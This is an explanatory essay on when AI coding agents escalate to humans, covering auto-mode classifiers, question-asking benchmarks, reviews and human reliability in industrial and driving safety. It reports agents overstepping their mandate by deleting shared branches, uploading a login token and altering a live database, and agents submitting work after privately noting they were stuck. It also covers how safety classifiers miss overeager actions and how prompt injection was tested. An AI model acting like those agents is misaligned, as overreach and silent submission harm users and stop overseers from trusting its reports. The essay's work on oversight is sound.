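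## Claude Code and other coding agents: when they stop and ask

Coding agents write and change software for developers. The developer who set the task usually also answers the agent's questions, so she knows what she wanted and, unlike OpenAI's reviewers, can act on what she learns. But she may not be paying enough attention. An agent can ask her to approve dozens of small steps in an afternoon, or work all night without asking her anything.

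### Four ways a person enters the loop

Suppose a developer at the online shop tells a coding agent, "Stop the refund form rejecting people who reported damage in time." The language model behind the agent chooses a first action, such as searching the shop's code for the word "refund". A program runs the search and returns the results to the model, which chooses the next action. The agent keeps reading files, editing them and running tests this way until the model judges the task finished or something stops it.

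The agent may stop to ask a clarifying question, such as whether to use the date of a customer's first email or the date she filled in the form, if the shop stores both. It may also ask for permission, perhaps before running a command that changes the customer database. The developer can interrupt if she sees it editing the wrong file. She or a colleague reviews the finished code, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that someone reads before it joins the main version of the software.

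Questions and permission requests are both escalations, but they have different triggers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model decides whether to ask a question. For most of the product's history, a rule triggered permission requests. By default, Claude Code asked before it ran a command or changed a file.

A permission request is a poor substitute for a question. If the agent has picked the wrong date without telling the developer, she may see only a request to run the tests, which she can correctly approve without learning about the choice.

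### How often people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. It measured how long Claude Code's turns lasted, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

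Users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new users, but they still leave about 91% of turns alone. Anthropic explains the increase by saying that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, summed up the same data by saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often, which also fits because they interrupt so few turns.

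The figures are weaker evidence that experienced users are watching closely. They are averages across each experience level, so they can't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The most experienced users in this data also used the tool unusually heavily. They had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

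Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks its questions outnumbered users' interruptions. These were the most common reasons for each:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
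| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The largest group of interruptions probably includes many missed escalations, because a user who breaks in to supply technical context is sometimes giving the agent something it should have asked for. The count of questions doesn't measure how often this happened, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations to check its sorting.

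Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. In the sample, 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible.

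### Approving 97 requests out of 100

Developers who get constant permission requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a classifier would take over most of these decisions.

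Users could reach a 97% approval rate without being careless, since most commands are harmless. But if every approval was correct, 97 of every 100 requests were unnecessary, and if some were careless, the requests were also failing as a safeguard. Anthropic suspects that some were careless, partly because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work. The difference is some evidence of carelessness, but a developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, while she has little reason to refuse a safe command.

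Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to the classifier.

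| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

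Paid testers in a test environment have less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk, so real users may do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, it would take a lot of bias to produce a 75-point gap, and the choice of testers doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions.

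### Commands that should have waited

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went too far. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic says the agents were so eager to finish the job that they took steps their users hadn't intended.

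In one example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on his own machine, and the agent issued a command to delete the shared ones. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs running on the cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

In both cases, a short question would have been better than a permission request. Asking "Do you mean only your own copies?" shows the user what the agent doesn't know. If the agent asks him to approve the deletion command instead, he has to decipher a line of code, and he is likely to assume it does what he just asked for.

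### Letting a classifier choose what a person sees

Anthropic's alternative, called auto mode, sorts actions by how much damage they could do. The agent can read and search files freely. It can edit files inside the project without asking, because version control keeps the earlier versions and a reviewer can see what changed. Most other actions, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project, go to the classifier.

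The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision with a plausible argument, such as a claim that the user had already approved something similar.

A quick first check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second check reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions:

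| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempted data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

This is the familiar tradeoff between needless and missed escalations. The second check avoids 810 interruptions per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. With so few overeager cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. The later experiment's miss rate was lower, at 11%, no doubt partly because its commands were clearly dangerous, while real overreach can closely resemble following the user's instructions.

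When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries a safer route, so a mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent hands off to a person. If it has no way to reach anyone, the program ends instead. That is a sensible default for most code, though it could leave a job half done. A developer who gets the handoff may not have looked at the session for an hour, so she starts without knowing what the agent has been doing.

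Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October the company announced that it would extend the mode to most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic also supports the change with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the figures exclude sessions that the safety systems never flagged.

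Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, recent Claude models without the classifier failed only 0.09% of the time on average, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is weak evidence of what the classifier adds.

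Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineers had earlier conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a developer who approves every action carefully. The experiment suggests that few people stay that careful for long.

### Benchmarks that leave something out

A classifier can stop a dangerous command, but it can't determine which of two dates the developer meant. The agent has to notice that the instruction is ambiguous and ask. Most coding benchmarks can't measure whether it does. They supply a complete task description and score only the final code, so an agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that asks.

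Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench to tell the two apart. It has 150 tasks from real software projects, in addition to the database tasks on which models did much worse once they had to ask for missing details. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task. Some information is missing, such as the value a program should use when it fails to read its input. Some is ambiguous, such as an instruction to handle a version number "appropriately". The rest is contradictory, as when one source gives administrators a special privilege and another denies it. The researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never solve by guessing.

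The main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

precision = questions that target a real gap / all questions asked

recall = gaps the agent asked about / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps. One agent asks 50 questions, and only four are relevant, each uncovering a different gap. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Another agent uncovers the same four gaps with five questions. Its recall and precision are both 80%, so it scores 80%.

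The results for the software tasks were poor, even though each model had three attempts at every task:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
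| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks when it had to ask, but it had the lowest Ask-F1 because so many of its questions were irrelevant. Ask-F1 penalizes an irrelevant question about as much as an overlooked gap. A developer who would lose a day to a wrong guess but ten seconds to an irrelevant question should give the wrong guess far more weight, as the threshold rule does.

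The share of tasks solved also understates how well the models ask questions, since an agent has to close every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 35% chance of finding each of four gaps, it finds all four only 1.5% of the time. With an 80% chance for each gap, it would still fail more than half the tasks. In real projects, a reviewer can often fix one wrong assumption in otherwise good code.

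The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing and continued confidently. Claude Opus 4.6 detected problems more often, but in 45% of its failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Those failures look easier to fix, since a second program could search for such statements and pause the task before the agent submits anything.

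Many of the gaps become visible only after work has started. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and about 11% of them when it had only the task description. A developer who is available to answer questions only at the start will therefore miss most of the important ones.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and got a further reward based on the share of gaps it found. Both its questions and its results improved. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned a general ability to detect missing information. However, the test sets had only 30 tasks each.

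Newer models have made the original results out of date. In an earlier version of Scale Labs' public ranking, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, solving 27.7% of all tasks when it had to ask. By October 2026, the ranking listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some of this progress may come from training on similar tasks. The benchmark also simulates an ideal colleague, who answers every relevant question immediately and never tires of being asked.

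*RealSWE* (2026) concludes that the most useful detail a user can add is the desired behaviour in a bug report and the motivation in a feature request. An agent could ask for these before it starts. For the refund form, the desired behaviour might be to count a claim as on time if the customer's first email arrived within the return window.

*RealSWE* gave its agents no chance to ask questions, but two other new benchmarks address clarification. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) replaces the full bug report with a short request and lets the agent message a simulated user who knows the rest. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) scores the three stages in its title separately, since a failed test of the finished code doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the request, planned badly or made a programming error.

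### Passing half-finished code to another model

If an agent gets stuck, a developer can switch to a more capable model partway through. *The Handoff Tax* measured what this costs with two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. The researchers switched models at seven different points and varied what the second model received. The costs below are averages per task and include the cheaper model's work, except in the first row, where the cheaper model did none.

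| What the stronger model starts with | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original task, with no earlier attempt | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| The original task, after an abandoned attempt | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| Edited files and full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Edited files and a summary by the cheaper model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
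| Edited files and a summary by the stronger model | 69.6% | $0.98 | 68.8% | $0.43 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |

The researchers calculated the second row from separate runs, assuming that the first attempt doesn't affect how well a fresh start works. That is reasonable here because a fresh start discards the first model's edits and history.

Who writes the summary affects cost more than quality. When the outgoing model wrote it, tasks cost $0.23 less with Claude and $0.16 less with GPT, probably because the expensive model no longer had to read the whole history. The share of tasks solved was also 2.2 percentage points higher with Claude, but no different with GPT. The researchers ran each task only once per setting, so the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

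The history was more useful in the other direction, when a stronger model began the task and a cheaper one finished it. Removing the history reduced the share of solved tasks from 65.6% to 60.9% with Claude and from 81.0% to 75.4% with GPT. A cheaper model with only the edited files took 1.6 times as many steps with Claude, and twice as many with GPT, as one that had a summary from the first model, apparently because it had to work out again what the first model had already found. The history saves the second model effort when the first model's work was good, but can mislead it otherwise.

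The choice of benchmark may make starting fresh look better than it is. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorized many of its problems, and a model that partly remembers the answer has little need for notes.

*The Handoff Tax* tested handoffs between models, not to people. The full history given to the stronger model didn't indicate that another model had written it, but a developer who takes over always knows that the earlier work isn't hers, and may distrust it more. She also reads far more slowly than a model, so a long history takes up her time, whereas giving it to a model costs money. A company could still use the same design to compare developers who see the agent's account of its work with developers who see only the edited files.

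### More code for the same reviewers

Reviewing the finished code is the last chance for a person to catch a wrong assumption, and there are more pull requests to review. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He et al. reported pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. Anthropic claims that company developers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests.

Suppose a team spends ten hours a week reviewing 20 pull requests, or half an hour on each. At 2.09 times the volume, it would need almost 21 hours. If it still has only ten, each review shrinks to about 14 minutes. The reviewers might then start approving code the way Claude Code's users approved commands, but with no later check before the code reaches customers. Smaller pull requests would take less time each, so the total review time could be well below 2.09 times the original.

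Removing permission requests makes the final review more important. Approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or a developer runs several at once, as *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) argues, but the approvals also showed an attentive developer what the agent was doing. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents now work overnight and engineers find finished pull requests in the morning, so an agent that misunderstood a task may have spent all night building on the mistake.

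Agents still often need human help during long tasks, which is hard to get overnight when the person who would help is asleep. OpenAI said in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

### Reconstructing a night's work

The shop's developer leaves her agent working on the refund form overnight. In the morning, she finds a pull request that changes 14 files and passes all the tests. Her review software shows every line the agent added or removed, but not how the agent interpreted "in time". The tests won't reveal a misinterpretation if the agent wrote them to match it.

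Before she can judge the code, the reviewer needs to know which assumptions the agent made instead of asking, and whether it changed any existing tests to make them pass. If it tried a simpler fix and gave up, she may also need to know why, or she might suggest the same fix in her review. She also has to check for changes outside the code, because version control won't restore a customer record that the agent altered while testing.

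The full log contains most of this, scattered among hundreds of commands, and a summary may leave out the one wrong assumption. A short structured note, like the one for the disputed refund, would suit her better:

- **Request as understood:** accept a claim if the customer reported damage within the return window.
- **Assumed without asking:** the first email counts as a report, even if it doesn't mention damage.
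- **Tried and dropped:** using the form's own date, because it rejected the customers in question.
- **Existing tests changed:** two.
- **Changed outside the code:** nothing.
- **Not checked:** customers who reported damage by phone.

Ordinary software can fill in some lines of the note from the log, such as the changed tests, so that they don't depend on the agent's account of itself. Anthropic hides that account from its classifier for the same reason. Only the agent can list its assumptions, and HiL-Bench suggests that it will overlook some. As with doctors who review an AI's draft, it may help the person receiving the note to write down their own interpretation before opening it.

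An agent working in the evening that does notice a gap in its instructions can build the rest of the form, leave the date rule unset, and put its question at the top of the pull request.

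## Counting a human fallback in a safety calculation

Engineers who assess a chemical plant often count a person's response to an alarm as one of its protections, and they estimate how often that person will fail. A company that relies on a developer to refuse a dangerous command, or on a remote assistant to recognize a school bus, is also counting a person as a protection, but usually without estimating how often that person will fail.

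### Multiplying the layers

A safety function is a defined action that brings a system to a safe state when a hazard arises, such as shutting off the steam that heats a reactor. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. In layer-of-protection analysis, engineers take one possible accident at a time, list everything that stands between its cause and the harm, and multiply:

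accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × each layer's probability of failure on demand

*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a November 2000 draft of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry. A reactor depends on cooling water. If the water fails, the pressure can rise, burst a plastic column and start a fire. The plant had lost cooling water once in 15 years, which the assessors rounded up to once in 10 years.

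| What has to happen | Value |
|---|---|
| Cooling water fails | 0.1 a year |
| Something ignites the vapour, despite controls on electrical equipment | 0.1 |
| The automatic temperature control fails to shut off the steam | 0.1 |
| The operator fails to respond to the low-flow alarm and shut off the steam | 0.1 |
| Someone is in the area, despite restricted access | 0.1 |
| The relief valve fails | 0.01 |
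| **All of these together** | **0.0000001 a year** |

The result is one such fire in ten million years, or one in a million years without the operator. Nobody has records that long, so the figure depends on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

The draft counts the operator partly because the alarm runs on a different controller from the temperature control, so one broken controller can't disable both. When the assessors consider a different cause, failure of the steam control, they stop counting the temperature control as a protection because a broken control can't protect the plant from its own failure. This raises the estimate tenfold.

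Operators can lose their credit in the same way. Beedle (2020) analysed a vessel that could overfill and gave the operator's response to a high-level alarm a value of 0.1 for one initiating cause. For another, the alarm couldn't count because it wasn't independent of the cause. For example, a level sensor that sticks at a low reading could let the vessel overfill and also keep the alarm silent, leaving the operator with no alarm to respond to.

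### What the operator needs to earn 0.1

The draft standard's table of typical values gives these failure rates for people: 1 in 100 for a trained person under no stress, 1 in 10 for an operator responding to an alarm, and between 5 and 10 in 10 for a person under stress. The usual credit of 0.1 therefore assumes fairly good conditions, and an analyst who uses it for a crisis could underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten.

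To deserve the credit, the operator needs a clear alarm, a written action to take, training in that action, enough time, and information that the original fault hasn't corrupted. INERIS, a French institute for industrial safety, judges what it calls human safety barriers by their independence, feasibility and response time. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) adds that the person must be physically able to do the job, and warns that operators are almost always busy with something else when an alarm sounds.

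Suppose the low-flow alarm sounds 15 minutes before the column would burst. The operator takes 1 minute to notice it, 6 to work out what is wrong and 5 to shut off the steam, which leaves 3 minutes. If she first has to spend 4 minutes finding a colleague to confirm the reading, she will be a minute too late, however skilled she is. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that estimates the decision time and the time for the corrective action in this way, then checks whether a credit of 0.1 is justified.

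The draft also requires that any layer counted in the calculation can be tested regularly. In the reactor example, staff remove the relief valve once a year and test it. The equivalent for an operator is a drill. Practitioners still disagree about how much credit an alarm response deserves. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that many struggle to decide and that some are very conservative.

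### A short human reliability calculation

Human reliability analysis replaces the standard 0.1 with an estimate for a particular task. HEART, a widely used method, starts with an error rate for a general type of task and raises it for conditions such as unfamiliarity or shortage of time. Kosmowski (2009) connects human reliability analysis with layer-of-protection analysis and the design of the alarm system.

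SPAR-H, which Gertman and colleagues (2005) developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, works similarly but separates diagnosis from action. It starts with a 0.01 chance of a wrong diagnosis and a 0.001 chance of a wrong action, then multiplies each by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress, training and the quality of the displays.

For the operator with the low-flow alarm, suppose the time for diagnosis is barely adequate (×10) and stress is high (×2):

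diagnosis: 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

The total is about 0.2, twice the usual credit. If the displays are also poor (×10), simple multiplication gives the diagnosis an error probability of 2, which is impossible. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable conditions:

(0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 0.67

The operator would now probably fail. The second digit means little, since the multipliers rest largely on expert judgement and comparison with other methods. The calculation is more useful for showing which improvement would help most. Here, either more time or better displays would reduce the chance of failure far more than a calmer operator would.

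### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the cracking plant but kept one unit running. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes what followed.

Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, though the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas to be burned and wasn't designed for so much liquid. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and formed a cloud that exploded about five hours after the trouble began. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

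HSE found that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective, and that their screens gave no proper overview of the process. Its later guidance sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000) reports that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds, so if they split the alarms evenly, each operator had less than five seconds per alarm.

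An analyst who had credited these operators with 0.1 for a single alarm would have assumed one clear signal on a quiet shift. The storm upset the plant and also filled the control room with alarms, so the operators were least able to respond just when they were needed. Waymo's remote assistants had a similar problem in the San Francisco blackout, which caused more requests than they could answer.

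The alarms were only part of the cause. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant change that nobody had properly assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With only a few alarms, the operators would still have had a false valve position on their screens, but they might have had time to doubt it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber's written procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

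The investigators' timeline is in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
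| 1.2 | The software recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing.

Fortune (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that "the system is not designed to alert the operator." According to the more exact final report, the car did sound an alert, a fifth of a second before impact. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the main protection was the operator, who had to notice the danger by herself.

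An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably also have been too late, because drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average. The software had been changing its classification of an object on the road for about four seconds, and those changes could have triggered an earlier, more useful warning. Using them as a trigger would also have caused many needless warnings, a tradeoff Uber was trying to avoid.

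Uber had also removed other safety layers. It had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. Supervisors could check on operators through cameras inside the cars but rarely did. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and the Volvo systems, and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

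NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They also described the actual operator's distraction as typical of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

If an operator grows complacent as the software improves, multiplying the software's new failure rate by the operator's old one underestimates the risk. Suppose the software mishandles 1 hazard in 100 and the operator misses 1 in 10 of those, so that 1 hazard in 1,000 gets past both. Engineers then make the software ten times better. If the operator relaxes and now misses half of the hazards it mishandles, 1 in 2,000 gets past both. The car is twice as safe, but anyone who kept the old figure for the operator would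 think it was ten times as safe.

### How car engineers count the driver

ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in cars' electronic systems, also gives credit for a person. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid harm. The standard calls the last of these controllability. The ratings together determine how rigorously the company must develop the system, from level A to the strictest, level D. For a potentially fatal hazard in a common driving situation, the levels are:

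| Controllability class | Drivers who could avoid harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | At least 90% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |

A further class, C0, covers hazards that practically anyone can control. The boundary between C2 and C3 corresponds to the plant operator's 0.1, but the engineers use it to decide how much other protection the car needs, not as a number to multiply.

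The classes make most sense for someone who is already driving. If the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver feels it at once through the wheel. A Level 3 driver who is reading email has no such contact with the road, so an engineer would need separate evidence before rating a sudden failure C1 or C2.

By the reasoning behind the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers avoid harm requires 29 test drivers in a row to do so. Showing that at least 99% do requires 299 in a row. The test drivers must also resemble real drivers, including tired ones.

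The central problem in Tempe was that the software misjudged what it detected. No sensor or component had failed, so ISO 26262 wouldn't have covered the problem. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with that kind of limitation.

### Three ways for an escalation to fail

Suppose the online shop gives an AI agent access to its customer database and relies on an engineer to stop the agent from deleting records by mistake. The agent has to recognize that a step is risky and escalate, the engineer has to see the request in time, and she has to make the right decision:

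success = P(escalates when needed) × P(person reached in time) × P(person decides rightly)

If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, the safeguard succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and fails about 27% of the time. A company that assumed the usual failure probability of 0.1 for the engineer would expect 10 failures in every 100 dangerous steps but get about 27. To bring the failure probability down to 0.1, each of the three probabilities would have to be about 0.965.

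The result depends on what the agent does when nobody answers. If it leaves the records alone, a late reply causes a delay but no damage. Success is then 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1), or about 0.82, and the failure rate falls from 27% to 18% with the same agent and engineer. A symptom checker can't reduce its failure rate this way because it has no harmless default.

As in the threshold formula, the last probability must describe the steps the agent escalates, not the engineer's everyday work.

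### When one cause affects several layers

The shop might add an automatic check that blocks dangerous commands. In this invented example, the check and the engineer each fail 10% of the time on average, but an outage makes them fail together. The check loses its connection to the data it needs while the engineer is dealing with forty other problems. Both therefore fail in more than the 1% of cases that multiplying the two rates would give.

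| | Ordinary cases (90% of the total) | During an outage (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check fails | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Person fails | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Both fail | 0.04% | 67% | 6.8% |

Dangerous steps get through almost seven times as often as you would calculate by multiplying the two averages, even though both are correct. Nearly all the failures happen during outages, so the pair would look almost perfect in a test on ordinary days.

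A shared cause has a different effect on the three steps of an escalation, because the escalation fails if any one of them fails. Suppose 80% of the dangerous steps come on ordinary days, when each escalation step succeeds with probability 0.98, and 20% come during outages, when that probability is 0.58. Each escalation step still succeeds 90% of the time on average, but overall success is about 79%, higher than the 73% found by multiplying the three averages. This is because the failures overlap, and an escalation that nobody receives can't also get a wrong answer. But success during an outage is only about 20%, which a single annual figure would hide.

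Anthropic's test of planted dangerous commands provides some data on whether human and classifier failures are related. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. The commands it missed may also have been harder for people to recognize. If the failures were independent, multiplying the two overall failure rates would predict that 9.5% of the commands would get past both, and 10.4% did. The gap is small mainly because the testers missed most of the commands, whether or not the classifier had blocked them. Six refusals are also too few for a firm conclusion.

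### Which probabilities anyone has measured

| What has to go right | Available figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The system escalates when needed | About 75% in Utah's prescription pilot; 24% to 36% of gaps in HiL-Bench's original software tasks | Physicians' opinions define "needed" in Utah, and newer models do better on HiL-Bench |
| The person gets the case in time | Doctors had no chance to read AMIE's material in 16 of 60 surveys | Waymo doesn't publish its longest waits |
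| The person decides rightly | Testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | They were paid testers with nothing of their own at risk |

These figures come from different systems, so multiplying them would be meaningless. Companies could most easily supply the middle probability, because their software already records when a request arrives and when someone opens it. Those records would still provide little information about a rare surge. The last probability is the hardest to estimate, because a wrong decision often goes unnoticed. The agent's answer in Austin is known only because a school bus was involved.

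Claude Code's manual approval is one of the few cases where the total can be roughly estimated. The program always asks and then waits, so the first two probabilities are close to 1. The total is therefore close to the testers' success rate of 13.6%, so the probability of failure on demand is about 0.86. The draft standard gives 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress, although the testers were more likely bored than stressed.

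### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

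- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police and border control. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

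The duty was due to take effect for most of the listed uses in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's refund chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, and cars have their own approval rules.

Article 14 sets no maximum response time or failure rate. A provider could supply a stop button and good instructions without measuring how often people press the button when they should. The word "effectively" gives regulators some room to ask for those measurements, and technical standards could define a test of effectiveness.

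### Green, Elish and the case for testing

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often don't improve the final decisions. The policies also cause harm, because having a person involved makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

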